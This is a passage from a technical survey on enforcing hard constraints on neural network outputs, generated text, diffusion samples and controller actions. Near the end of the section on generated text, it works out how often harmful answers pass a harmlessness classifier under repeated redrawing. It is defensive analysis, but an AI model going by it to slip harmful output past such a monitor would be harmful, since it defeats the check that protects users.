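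The second test uses a problem from Donti and colleagues. The network must choose 100 numbers that minimize an objective made of squares and sines, subject to 50 linear equalities and 50 linear inequalities. This gives 100 constraint rows for 100 outputs, the most HardNet's formula allows. The sines make the objective non-convex, so the classical optimizer is slow.

| Method | Cost reached (lower is better) | Constraints broken | Time on the test set |
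|---|---|---|---|
| Classical optimizer | −14.28 | none | 1,182 ms |
| HardNet | −14.10 | none | 6.7 ms |
| DC3 | −12.57 | none | 9.6 ms |
| Network trained with a penalty | −13.13 | all 50 equalities | 0.4 ms |
| Plain network | −27.43 | all 50 equalities, 12 inequalities | 0.3 ms |

The plain network's objective value is far below the optimum only because the network does not account for the constraints. HardNet's objective value is within about 1.3% of the optimizer's, while DC3's is 12% away. HardNet took 22 minutes to train and DC3 took an hour, compared with 78 seconds for the network with a penalty.

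Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on problems of the same kind, both at the original size and at ten times that size, with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. They counted a solution as optimal if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of the optimum. Πnet met both thresholds on the vast majority of 1,024 test problems. On the large problems, DC3's constraint violations and objective values were both too high for practical use. A third network, which computed the projection with the general-purpose optimization library JAXopt, did better than DC3 but clearly worse than Πnet, and took about 14 hours to train on the large problems.

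DC3 was the fastest method at run time. On one large problem, it took 1.6 milliseconds, compared with 6.3 milliseconds for Πnet, 58 milliseconds for the JAXopt version and about 10 seconds for the classical solver. For all 1,024 problems, Πnet took 0.28 seconds and the classical solver nearly three hours. Πnet's speed advantage over classical solvers depends on the size and difficulty of the problem. On a single small problem with a convex cost, a classical solver took 1.9 milliseconds and Πnet took 5.5.

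DC3's weakness seems real, at least on this family of problems, and not just a result of poor tuning by Grontas and colleagues, who designed Πnet. DC3 failed to train on the large problems with its default settings, so they had to reduce its correction step size to 10⁻⁸. More correction steps and a smaller penalty did not close the gap. In Donti and colleagues' own test on the small non-convex problem, DC3's objective value was on average 8% above the optimum, which would also miss the 5% threshold.

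### Curved constraints

Πnet requires a convex feasible set. Grontas and colleagues used it to plan a vehicle's path over 750 time steps, with about 9,000 variables and constraints, but they left out collision avoidance because the region outside an obstacle is not convex. The equations of a turning vehicle also make the feasible set non-convex, because they involve sines and cosines.

A common remedy is to replace each curved constraint with its tangent at the current point, project onto the tangent and repeat. ENFORCE does this for equality constraints. For example, if the second output must equal the square of the first, the raw output (1, 2) is off by 1. Projecting onto the tangent gives (1.4, 1.8), which is off by 0.16. The next step reduces the violation to 0.003, and the one after that to less than a millionth. The result is roughly (1.35, 1.82), while the point on the curve nearest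 the raw output is (1.37, 1.87). Repeated projection therefore ends on the curve, but usually not at the point nearest the raw output.

ENFORCE does not handle inequalities. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend the idea to both kinds of constraint with the update

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y),

where r(y) lists the current violations and J contains the slopes of all the constraints at y. With ε = 0 and linear constraints, this is HardNet's formula. With curved constraints, that formula can get stuck. It moves only parallel to the boundary of a constraint that already holds, and the region where all the constraints hold may lie in another direction. A positive ε lets a satisfied constraint give way a little, so the point can move across. It also makes the matrix invertible whatever the number of constraints.

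The price of ε is that no step finishes the job, even when the constraint is linear. With ε = 2 and a plan 20 megawatts over the demand, each step removes half of the remaining excess. Goertzen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, violations shrink at a steady rate of this kind. Let V = ½‖r(y)‖² measure the total violation. They assume that the slope of V changes at a rate of at most L, that the constraints themselves are not arbitrarily steep, and that

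½‖∇V‖² ≥ μV for some μ > 0.

The last condition means that V has a noticeable slope wherever a violation remains, so the process cannot stall there. If a feasible point exists and ε is greater than L/2, each step multiplies V by at most a fixed factor below 1, so V falls below any given tolerance after enough steps.

The slope condition can fail when there are obstacles. At the exact centre of an elliptical obstacle, the slopes are all zero, so they give no direction out. If an otherwise feasible plan includes a position at that point, that position would not move.

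Goertzen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that must reach a target without entering such an obstacle. Each plan has 50 variables and 80 constraints. After 500 steps, the plans' objective values averaged 1.4% above the optimum over 100 starting positions, compared with 13.6% for DC3. The worst intrusion into the obstacle region was 0.006, compared with 0.066 for DC3. But the plans violated the equations of motion by as much as 0.058, so the planned commands would not produce exactly the planned positions and headings. DC3 used completion to satisfy those equations exactly.

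The theorem does not appear to cover this test. The equation for the robot's heading, as Goertzen and colleagues write it, alone makes L greater than 2, so the theorem would require ε to be more than 1, and they used 0.3. The violations could still become small because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did, but only the experiment shows this for ε = 0.3.

### Training with or without the layer

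An engineer can train an ordinary network and attach the projection layer afterwards. This is the only option if the network can't be retrained, and the error inequality makes it fairly safe for a network trained to imitate correct answers. However, the inequality only limits the distance from the correct answer, and a plan close to the best one can still be expensive.

The risk is greater when the network learns by minimizing an objective directly. Grontas and colleagues give an example in which the objective is lowest at x + 2, but the constraint is y ≤ x, and the best permitted output is x − 2. A network trained without the constraint learns to return x + 2, which projection turns into x, while one trained through the projection layer can learn to return x − 2. If the objective is linear, training without constraints may not converge, because ever larger outputs keep lowering the objective.

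On the problem with 100 variables, a network trained through the layer for eight seconds produced solutions with an objective value 0.22% above the optimum, and training for 50 seconds reduced this to 0.07%. A network trained with a penalty for eight seconds, with the layer added only at run time, was 2.2% above the optimum, and further training did not help.

Donti and colleagues found that applying correction during training had a much larger effect on two problems and none on a third. On their convex problem, where the optimum is −15.05, DC3 reached −13.46 with correction during training but only −1.39 when correction began at run time. On their non-convex problem, the objective value worsened from −10.66 to −0.29. On AC power flow, it was the same either way. They suggest that the power grid's inequalities may be easier to satisfy, so the network has less to learn from the correction.

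Training through a layer is also difficult because the layer can map many raw outputs to the same corrected output. HardNet, for example, maps (66, 50), (67, 50) and (66, 51) all to (60, 40). Small changes to the raw output then don't change the corrected output, so the gradient is zero. If the correct plan is (50, 50), the gradient from this example doesn't show which way to adjust the network. Min and Azizan show that the gradient vanishes whenever the direction in which the corrected output should move is a linear combination of the violated constraints' coefficient vectors. This always happens when there are as many constraints as outputs and every constraint is violated.

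Nearest-point projection has the same problem at corners, such as for the raw output (75, 45), but loses less of the gradient along an edge. For example, it projects (66, 50) to (58, 42). Shifting one megawatt of raw output from one generator to the other there shifts the released plan by the same amount, so the gradient can lead towards (50, 50).

In practice, training uses many examples at once, and the others may move the network out of such a spot. Min and Azizan demonstrated this with a tiny network that got stuck on the boundary when trained on one example with a small step size. Either adding a second example or making the step size ten times larger freed it. They also suggest a warm start, training first with a penalty instead of the layer, so that most raw outputs are already feasible when the layer is added. In the test with 100 variables, they trained without the layer for the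 first 100 rounds.

DC3 needs to keep its penalty throughout training. Without it, the largest violation on the convex problem averaged 23.8, because the network's outputs were too far from satisfying the constraints for ten correction steps to fix. But the penalty can also pull the network away from minimizing its objective, and Grontas and colleagues suspect that this is one reason DC3's solutions have high objective values. A warm start avoids this conflict because the penalty is gone by the time the network learns the finer differences in the objective.

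| Method | Constraints | Guarantee | Work per output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear, with independent rows and no more rows than outputs | Exact, apart from rounding | One linear system | Large moves when constraints are nearly parallel |
| Πnet | Convex | Linear equalities exact, the rest to a tolerance | 50 passes in the tests | Violations remain if it stops too early |
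| RAYEN | Convex and the same for every input | Exact, apart from rounding | One scaling, after costly preparation | No interior point when the constraints change |
| Mixing with a safe network | Linear | Exact wherever the safe output is feasible | A second network and one scaling | Inputs outside the proven range |
| DC3 | Linear or curved | Equalities by completion; inequalities converge for linear constraints only | 5 or 10 correction steps in the original tests | Unsuitable step size, or equations that cannot be solved for the chosen outputs |
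| ENFORCE | Curved equalities | To a tolerance, if the steps converge | One linear system per step | Cannot handle inequalities |
| HardNet++ | Linear or curved | Any tolerance, if the slope conditions hold | 500 steps in the test | Stalls where the slopes vanish |

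## Enforcing constraints on generated text and samples

The constraint layers described so far correct a single output. A language model or image generator defines a probability distribution over possible outputs and draws one at random. For such a model, one can project the distribution itself. The result should be the distribution closest to the model's among all those that give invalid outputs zero probability.

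### Conditioning as projection

The usual measure of closeness between distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions q and p over outputs y, it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

summed over the outputs that q can produce. The divergence is zero if q and p are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p changes its value, and the order matters here. If the model p sometimes produces invalid outputs, D(p‖q) is infinite for every q that never does, so it can't tell the candidates apart.

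Let p(y) be the probability that the model outputs y, and let Z be the probability that its output is valid. Conditioning the model on validity gives the distribution p_C, which assigns p(y)/Z to each valid output and zero to the rest. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.5, "no" with 0.3 and "maybe" with 0.2, and only "yes" and "no" are valid. Then Z is 0.8, and conditioning gives "yes" 0.625 and "no" 0.375, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3.

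The proof that p_C is the projection takes one substitution. If q produces only valid outputs, then p(y) = Z·p_C(y) for each of them, and so

D(q‖p) = D(q‖p_C) − log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on q, and D(q‖p_C) is zero only if q equals p_C. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) takes p_C as the ideal target for constrained text. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) proves the same result for continuous samples.

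The simplest way to sample from p_C is rejection sampling, which draws outputs from the model until one is valid. This takes 1/Z draws on average, or 1,000 if one output in a thousand is valid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of draws in a single run has no upper limit.

### Masking one token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Grammar-constrained decoding changes these probabilities so that the finished text follows a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid strings. The grammar might describe a programming language, or records in the data format JSON with certain fields. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the basic procedure:

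1. A parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that can still lead to a valid string.
2. The program masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
3. The program picks the next token from this new distribution and returns to the first step.

If the next value must be a whole number, for example, the mask allows digits and a minus sign but removes letters. A single token often spans several grammar symbols, such as a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) therefore precomputes which tokens fit each parser state to make the check at each step fast.

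Masking needs only one draw, but it isn't the exact projection. Suppose the model starts with token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. Without masking, it would go on to produce a valid string 1% of the time after A and always after B. The probability of a valid output is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 starting with A and 0.1 starting with B. Exact conditioning gives A a probability of 0.009/0.109, or about 8%. Masking leaves A at 90%, because both tokens can lead to a valid string. After A, later masks then force the text into continuations that were very unlikely under the model.

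To match exact conditioning, the program would have to choose each next token v with a probability proportional to

p(v | text so far) · c(v),

where c(v) is the probability that the model, continuing freely after v, ends up with a valid string. Masking in effect replaces c(v) with 1 whenever it is above zero. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that the two agree at a given step only if c(v) is the same for every allowed token.

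In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the distortion by asking a language model for a binary string ending in 1. Without constraints, the model did this about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows every five-digit string starting with 1 but only 00000 starting with 0. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model gives 0 and 1 similar probabilities as the first digit, and after a 0 the mask forces four more zeros.

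Nie and colleagues measured the gap as a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is at most 1, and it is 0.82 for the first token in the A and B example. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the distance between masking and exact conditioning was 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. It was 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets, an extreme case because the unconstrained model would have produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

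### Sampling closer to the exact distribution

No fast method is known for computing c(v) in general. Pachet and Roy (*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, 2026) prove that the problem is hard even if the only requirement is an exact length. They construct a model that writes m random bits, then stops if the bits satisfy a given logical formula and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. The probability that it stops right after the m bits is the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2^m, so computing this probability amounts to counting the solutions. The correction is feasible when a program can list all the valid strings. Nie and colleagues applied it to JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings, and the distance fell to zero within numerical precision.

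Park and colleagues instead estimate c(v) from earlier samples. Their method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking. After generating each string, it adds up the probability that the masks removed and lowers its estimates of c(v) accordingly. The estimates converge to the true values, but on some tasks the output distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. ASAp produced correct solutions 38% more often than masking on one set of programming problems and 73% less often on another.

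*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARS, a method based on rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid strings. At each position in a string, CARS also uses the parser to find which tokens would have been invalid there and removes their probability from all later draws. Only invalid strings lose probability, so the accepted strings follow the exact conditional distribution. In the A and B example, if the parser can recognize A's invalid continuations by their first token, a single draw that starts with A removes all 0.891 of the invalid probability. Every later draw is valid, and about 8% start with A.

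In one test of CARS, a model had to turn 1,034 questions into database queries. Queries from CARS returned the right result 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for masking. CARS needed 1.11 draws per query, compared with 2.06 for plain rejection sampling. In another test, the model wrote molecules as strings of text. Chemistry software accepted 87% of the molecules from CARS and 70% of those from masking. Both methods used the same grammar, and the results varied widely between trials. CARS needed 183 draws to collect 100 molecules, while rejection sampling needed 793. CARS helps less when violations show up late. For example, if the grammar requires a particular token in position 20, the parser can't rule out anything during the first 19, so each discarded string removes very little probability.

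Training can reduce the number of wasted draws. Kim and colleagues train a copy of the model to satisfy the constraint more often and then discard the remaining failures. Let a be the retrained model, r the share of its outputs that are valid, and g the distribution of those valid outputs. They prove that

D(p_C‖a) = D(p_C‖g) − log r.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so bringing *a* closer to the ideal *p_C* limits both the distortion and the number of draws.

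*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model with the mask applied. It rewards outputs that are likely under the original model and contain enough information for that model to reconstruct the input. On three tasks, including labelling scientific abstracts and extracting names, it scored on average 9.8 points higher than masking that always picks the most likely allowed token. The trained model needs no extra computation at run time, but its outputs don't follow the original model's conditional distribution.

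### Whether masking lowers accuracy

Masking compares badly with exact conditioning but more favorably with an unconstrained model. At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their sum, which is at most 1, so it never lowers them. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, conclude that masking never makes a valid correct answer less likely, as long as the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. If the correct answer in the earlier example is the only string that starts with B, its probability is 10% both without constraints and with masking, and 92% with exact conditioning. In the paper's experiments under matched conditions, masking equalled or beat unconstrained decoding, with gains of up to 17.4%.

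The result does not protect the reasoning itself, because a grammar that also governs the steps leading to the answer may exclude steps the model needs. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that merely requesting a format such as JSON lowered the accuracy of six open models by 3.9 points on average, and that masking lowered it by another 1.6 points. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely and then converted its answer to the required format. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request alone.

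The accuracy lost to masking also varies widely between models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a JSON grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Engineers therefore have to measure the effect on the model they will use.

### Projecting a sample while it forms

Images and weather maps consist of continuous numbers, so there is no list of next tokens to mask. A diffusion model generates them by starting from random noise and removing some of it in each of many steps. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024) adds a projection after every step:

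x_{t−1} = P(denoise(x_t)),

where x_t is the sample with t steps to go and P is the projection.

Denoising as usual and projecting once at the end takes less computation. If the projection is exact, the result is just as feasible, but every sample that violated the constraint lands on the boundary. Projecting each sample this way differs from projecting the whole distribution, as conditioning does. Suppose a model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and valid outputs must be at least 1. Conditioning keeps only the 16% of outputs above 1, which average 1.53. A final projection keeps those and moves the other 84% to exactly 1, which lowers the average to 1.08.

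A late correction also leaves no denoising steps for the rest of the sample to adapt to it. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) reports that enforcing constraints only in the last step guaranteed valid images but did not improve their quality. That experiment sampled exactly under the constraint instead of projecting to the nearest valid point, so it is only indirect evidence about a final projection.

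Projecting after every step gives the model time to adapt, but *Integration Matters* (2026) warns that repeatedly projecting noisy samples can distort the denoising path. A physical law, for example, describes clean data, so a sample that is still half noise need not obey it. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, add that repeated projection can draw many samples towards the same few feasible points. Their method, PPR, adjusts the noisy sample until its denoised version meets the constraint. It then adds fresh noise to that version, which restores the lost variety, and may repeat both operations before moving to the next step.

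The experiments compared PPR with six other methods on two problems. In the first, the samples were points in a plane that had to lie on a curve. Quality was measured by mixing the generated points with correct ones and counting how often neighbors came from different groups, which should happen half the time if the two distributions match. In the second, the samples were solutions of an equation for chaotic waves and had to agree with observations at three moments. The table shows results for PPR, projected diffusion (PDM) and CPS, which projects the current estimate of the clean sample instead of the noisy sample.

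| Method | Points: violations | Points: mixing rate (ideal 0.5) | Points: time | Waves: violations | Waves: error | Waves: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 21.0% | 0.375 | 14.9 s | 17.3% | 0.503 | 80 s |
| CPS | 68.4% | 0.373 | 5.9 s | 100% | 1.179 | 51 s |
| PDM | 98.6% | 0.002 | 10.8 s | 99.2% | 1.137 | 296 s |

PDM did very badly here, but these constraints are curved, so its projections were only approximate. The results provide little evidence about linear constraints. Even PPR broke the constraint in about a fifth of cases, so it can't enforce a hard constraint without a further check. None of the seven methods projects only once at the end, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra computation of repeated projections improves the results.

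Some language models also work by diffusion and fill in all positions of a text over several steps. Within one step, such a model predicts each position independently, which makes exact conditioning much easier than in a model that writes from left to right. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives an algorithm that samples exactly from a step's prediction, conditioned on any rule that can be checked by a finite automaton, a program that reads the text once and has a fixed number of internal states.

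### Valid outputs that are still wrong

A grammar checks only the form of an output, so a valid output can still be false. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 language models a source text, a question and a JSON schema, which lists the required fields and their types. GPT-5.4 scored highest overall. Its responses fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were correct, and only 46.9% of the responses were entirely correct. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "American", but strictness is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

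Masking can force a model to invent a value. If a schema requires a date of birth and the document contains none, every permitted output includes a made-up date. Allowing an empty value lets the model abstain on that field. Enforcement can also fail on large schemas. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the schema-enforcing services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each supported only part of the JSON schema language, and that none produced a valid output for company filings, whose schema had 369 fields.

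A length limit can also break the guarantee, because masking ensures only that the text so far can still become valid. As Parys and colleagues note, a model may keep opening brackets without ever completing a string, and if the limit cuts it off there, the output is invalid. A parser that counts the remaining tokens can prevent this by allowing only tokens that leave enough room to complete the string, though the content may then end abruptly.

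For a requirement such as "harmless", no exact checker exists. A harmful answer can begin in the same way as a harmless one, so there may be no single token to mask. A developer can instead train a classifier to judge whole answers and draw new ones until one passes. The guarantee then covers the classifier's verdict, and the classifier makes mistakes. Let h be the share of the model's answers that are harmful, m the share of harmful answers that the classifier misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly rejects. Among the answers that pass, the harmful share is

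hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)).

Suppose the classifier passes 10% of harmful answers (m) and rejects 2% of harmless ones (f). If 1% of the model's answers are harmful, about 0.1% of those that pass are harmful. If a request makes half the answers harmful, that share rises to 9%. If a request makes all of them harmful, a program that keeps drawing until an answer passes will release a harmful one after ten draws on average. Each new draw gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake, so the program should stop after a few attempts and withhold the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the program releases a harmful answer to such a request 10% of the time with a limit of one attempt, and 27% of the time with a limit of three.

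## Keeping a moving system safe by correcting its actions

A length limit can leave a half-written text with no valid ending. The same problem is more dangerous in moving machines, where each action changes which actions are safe afterwards. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so this car needs 10 m. If it is 2 m from a wall, its position still breaks no rule, but every command leads to a crash. Full braking only lowers the impact speed to 8.9 m/s. If the car had been moving at a steady speed, its last chance to stop was 8 m earlier.

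A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes or replaces those that could lead to a failure. It therefore has to keep the car out of states like this one. A state is everything that matters for the future motion, here the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The filter needs a set of states that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls control invariant, which means that from every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. The states with d ≥ v²/10 form such a set for the car, because full braking reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount.

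A filter that keeps the system inside a control invariant set always has a safe action to return. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility, meaning that if the filter's problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Zhang and Mo had to assume recursive feasibility for their airtime scheduler. The filters below obtain it in different ways.

### Control barrier functions

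A control barrier function h is negative in every unsafe state. The filter keeps the system in the set where h ≥ 0 by enforcing dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a rate per second. If h falls as fast as this condition allows, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never crosses it.

If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, the chain rule gives dh/dt = ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u), which is linear in u. The filter returns the action nearest to the proposed one, k(x), by solving a quadratic program:

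minimize ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

With a single barrier function and no other limits on u, this needs no solver. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give the solution as a formula. Let η = ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)k(x)) + αh(x), the margin by which the proposed action meets the condition. If η is zero or more, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter returns

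u = k(x) − η b/‖b‖², where b = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x).

This is the formula for projecting onto one linear constraint, written in terms of the motion.

The simplest case is a robot whose controller sets its speed directly. Let h be the distance d to a wall and u the speed towards it. Then dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αd. With α = 1 per second and the wall 2 m away, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 5 m/s to 2 m/s. As the robot approaches, the limit falls in proportion to the remaining distance, so the robot slows smoothly without ever reaching the wall.

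The argument assumes that the filter updates the speed continuously. A computer that updates it every T seconds holds each speed for that long, so a robot moving at the maximum allowed speed reduces its distance to the wall from d to (1 − αT)d in each step. With T = 0.1 s, 90% of the distance remains after each step. With T = 1.5 s, a robot moving at 2 m/s would cover 3 m in one step, so it hits a wall 2 m away after one second.

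Schoellig and colleagues give a version for discrete steps, in which h may fall by at most its current value in one step. For the robot this means uT ≤ d, so the speed limit at 2 m is 1.33 m/s. But the condition applies only at the ends of the steps, so a fast robot could satisfy it while being on one side of a thin post at one step and on the other side at the next. The engineer has to rule out such jumps separately.

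### What the brakes can do

A real car's controller sets the acceleration, not the speed, so the distance to the wall no longer works as a barrier function. Its rate of change is −v, which the current command does not affect. Min and Azizan have the same problem with their simulated vehicle and solve it by combining the original function with its rate of change. For the car, this gives h = κd − v for some rate κ. Keeping h above zero keeps the speed below κd, as in the robot example, and the rate of change of h includes the acceleration.

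But the filter may then require more braking than the car can produce. With κ = 1 per second and the car 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, h is zero and the condition requires braking at 10 m/s². The brakes can provide only 5 m/s², so no available command satisfies the constraint, even though full braking would still stop the car in time. With κ = 0.5 per second, the required braking stays within 5 m/s² at speeds up to 10 m/s. But a car travelling at 10 m/s must then start slowing down 20 m from the wall, twice its actual stopping distance.

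*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a general trade-off in which higher rates restrict the system less but make the filter more short-sighted. A better choice for the car is h = d − v²/10, which accounts for the brakes' limit. Full braking always satisfies its condition, and the car can use the whole stopping distance. Such a function is difficult to find for a machine with complicated dynamics, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the functions engineers do find usually cover only some of the safe states.

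### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive safety filter plans ahead at every step, which avoids the search for a good barrier function. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) sets out the basic version. The filter looks for a sequence of actions, all within the actuators' limits, that keeps every predicted state within the constraints and ends in a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. Among such plans, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action. It carries out only that first action and then plans again.

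Suppose the car is 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, its controller proposes to hold that speed, and the filter plans in steps of one second. Holding the speed would leave 5 m after the first second, but the car would need 10 m to stop. The safe plan closest to the proposal brakes at 2.5, 5 and 2.5 m/s² in three successive seconds, which stops the car just at the wall, though a real filter would add a margin. The filter therefore brakes at 2.5 m/s² for the first second.

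One second later, the rest of the plan, followed by standing still, is a complete plan from the new state, so the filter's problem has a solution whatever the controller proposes next. Repeating this argument at every step proves recursive feasibility. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a system can also carry on with the old plan whenever the solver fails to find a new one.

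The proof holds only if the car ends up where the model predicts. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 2 m/s² instead of 2.5 in the first second, the car then has 6 m left but needs 6.4 m to stop. No safe plan exists any more, so a basic predictive filter has nothing to return.

Wabersich and Zeilinger add a recovery step. The program first finds the smallest constraint violations that make some plan possible, and then chooses the plan closest to the proposed action among those that violate the constraints no further. This step always gives an action, but on its own it may never return the system to a state from which the original problem has a solution. They therefore tighten the constraints slightly more at each later step of the plan and apply a barrier function to its last state. They prove that the system then returns to the safe region from a range of states outside it, if no further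 disturbance occurs. The method can bring a car back into its lane after a gust of wind, but it can't reverse harm that has already happened, such as damage from a collision.

Planning also takes time. For a linear system with linear constraints, each plan is the solution of a quadratic program. For nonlinear dynamics the problem is no longer convex, and a solver may be slow or miss a plan that exists. A related method, model predictive shielding, takes less computation. It simulates one fixed backup, such as full braking, from the state the proposed action would lead to. If the backup ends safely, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise it starts the backup at once. In the example, the backup would brake at 5 m/s² in the first second, twice as hard as necessary.

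### Computing the safe set in advance

Reachability analysis computes the set of safe states before deployment. A program starts from the states that already violate a constraint and works backwards to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest control invariant set, which for the car is d ≥ v²/10. The learned controller acts freely inside this set. At the edge, the filter switches to the action that moves the system back most strongly, which for the car is full braking.

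This method leaves the system the most freedom to act, but a program usually stores the result on a grid over all the states. With 100 grid points for each number in the state, a car described by two numbers needs 10,000 points, and a system described by six needs a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four numbers. Larger systems require approximations, such as a neural network trained to predict whether a state is safe, and the guarantee then depends on the approximation's accuracy.

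### Projecting, replacing or masking actions

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to make a controller take a safe action once the set of safe actions is known. Projection returns the safe action nearest to the one proposed. Replacement substitutes either a random safe action or the output of a fixed failsafe controller, whatever the unsafe action was. Masking lets the controller choose only from the safe actions, as a grammar does with tokens.

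Suppose the robot 2 m from the wall can move at speeds from −5 to 5 m/s, and everything up to 2 m/s is safe. Projection turns a proposal of 5 m/s into 2 m/s, while a failsafe controller might stop the robot. Masking is straightforward if the possible speeds form a short list, but harder if they form a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues propose a version that rescales all possible actions to fit a safe range with the same centre as the full range, here −2 to 2 m/s. This turns a proposal of 5 m/s into 2 m/s, but it also reduces a proposal of 1 m/s, which was already safe, to 0.4 m/s.

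They compared the methods in reinforcement learning, where a controller (called a policy) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated drone hovering in two dimensions. They tested five learning algorithms, with ten training runs each. None of the three methods allowed any safety violations. Without a filter, the same algorithms still had violations after they had stopped improving.

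On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and required intervention less often than projection. Krasowski and colleagues found that projection puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row can nearly exhaust them. Small rounding errors can then leave the solver without a solution, so the system still needs a fallback. They recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

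The result may not hold for other kinds of task. In both benchmarks the goal lies in the middle of the safe region, so moving away from the edge also tends to help with the task. If the best route runs close to an obstacle, a random safe action could reduce task performance much more than a small correction would.

### A vehicle trained with its constraint layer

A filter that always returns the action nearest to the proposal can still perform badly, because it accounts for only the present moment. Min and Azizan tested this on a simulated vehicle that must reach a target behind two elliptical obstacles. Its controller sets the forward and turning acceleration every 0.02 seconds, and each obstacle adds one barrier condition. The objective to be minimized depends mostly on the squared distance from the target, summed along the path.

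Every method in the table starts from a simple controller that ignores the obstacles. The plain filter in the first row projects this controller's actions. In the other rows, a neural network adds its output to the controller's actions, and Min and Azizan trained the network to lower the cost from 1,000 random starting positions. HardNet passes the sum through its constraint layer both in training and in use.

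| Controller | Cost | Largest violation of the barrier conditions | Time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| Network without constraints | 422 | 158 | 0.2 ms |

HardNet's cost is 45% lower than the plain filter's, and neither violates the constraints. A network trained with the layer in place can learn to steer around an obstacle early, whereas the plain filter keeps following a controller that heads towards it. HardNet's cost is 23% higher than the unconstrained network's, partly because of the safety margin built into the barrier conditions.

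The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the layer and how much from the training. Separating the two would require testing a network trained with a penalty, with its outputs passed through the plain filter at run time. Such a network already comes close to meeting the conditions before filtering, so it might do nearly as well as HardNet.

### Bad measurements and conflicting limits

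Every filter relies on measurements of the state. If the distance sensor reads half a metre too high, the robot with α = 1 per second may travel at d + 0.5 m/s, and it reaches the wall at 0.5 m/s. An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds half a metre can restore the guarantee by subtracting that much from each reading, although the robot may then stop up to a metre short. Krasowski and colleagues require in general that the measured state be within known bounds of the true one and that the model cover every motion the real system can make. A camera system that feeds the filter therefore also needs verification, and a model learned from data needs a bound on its error.

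Constraints can also conflict. The wall 2 m ahead limits the robot to 2 m/s. Suppose a vehicle 1 m behind the robot drives toward it at 4 m/s. The gap between them shrinks at 4 − u metres per second, and a barrier condition with the same α requires u to be at least 3 m/s. No speed satisfies both conditions, although each can be satisfied on its own.

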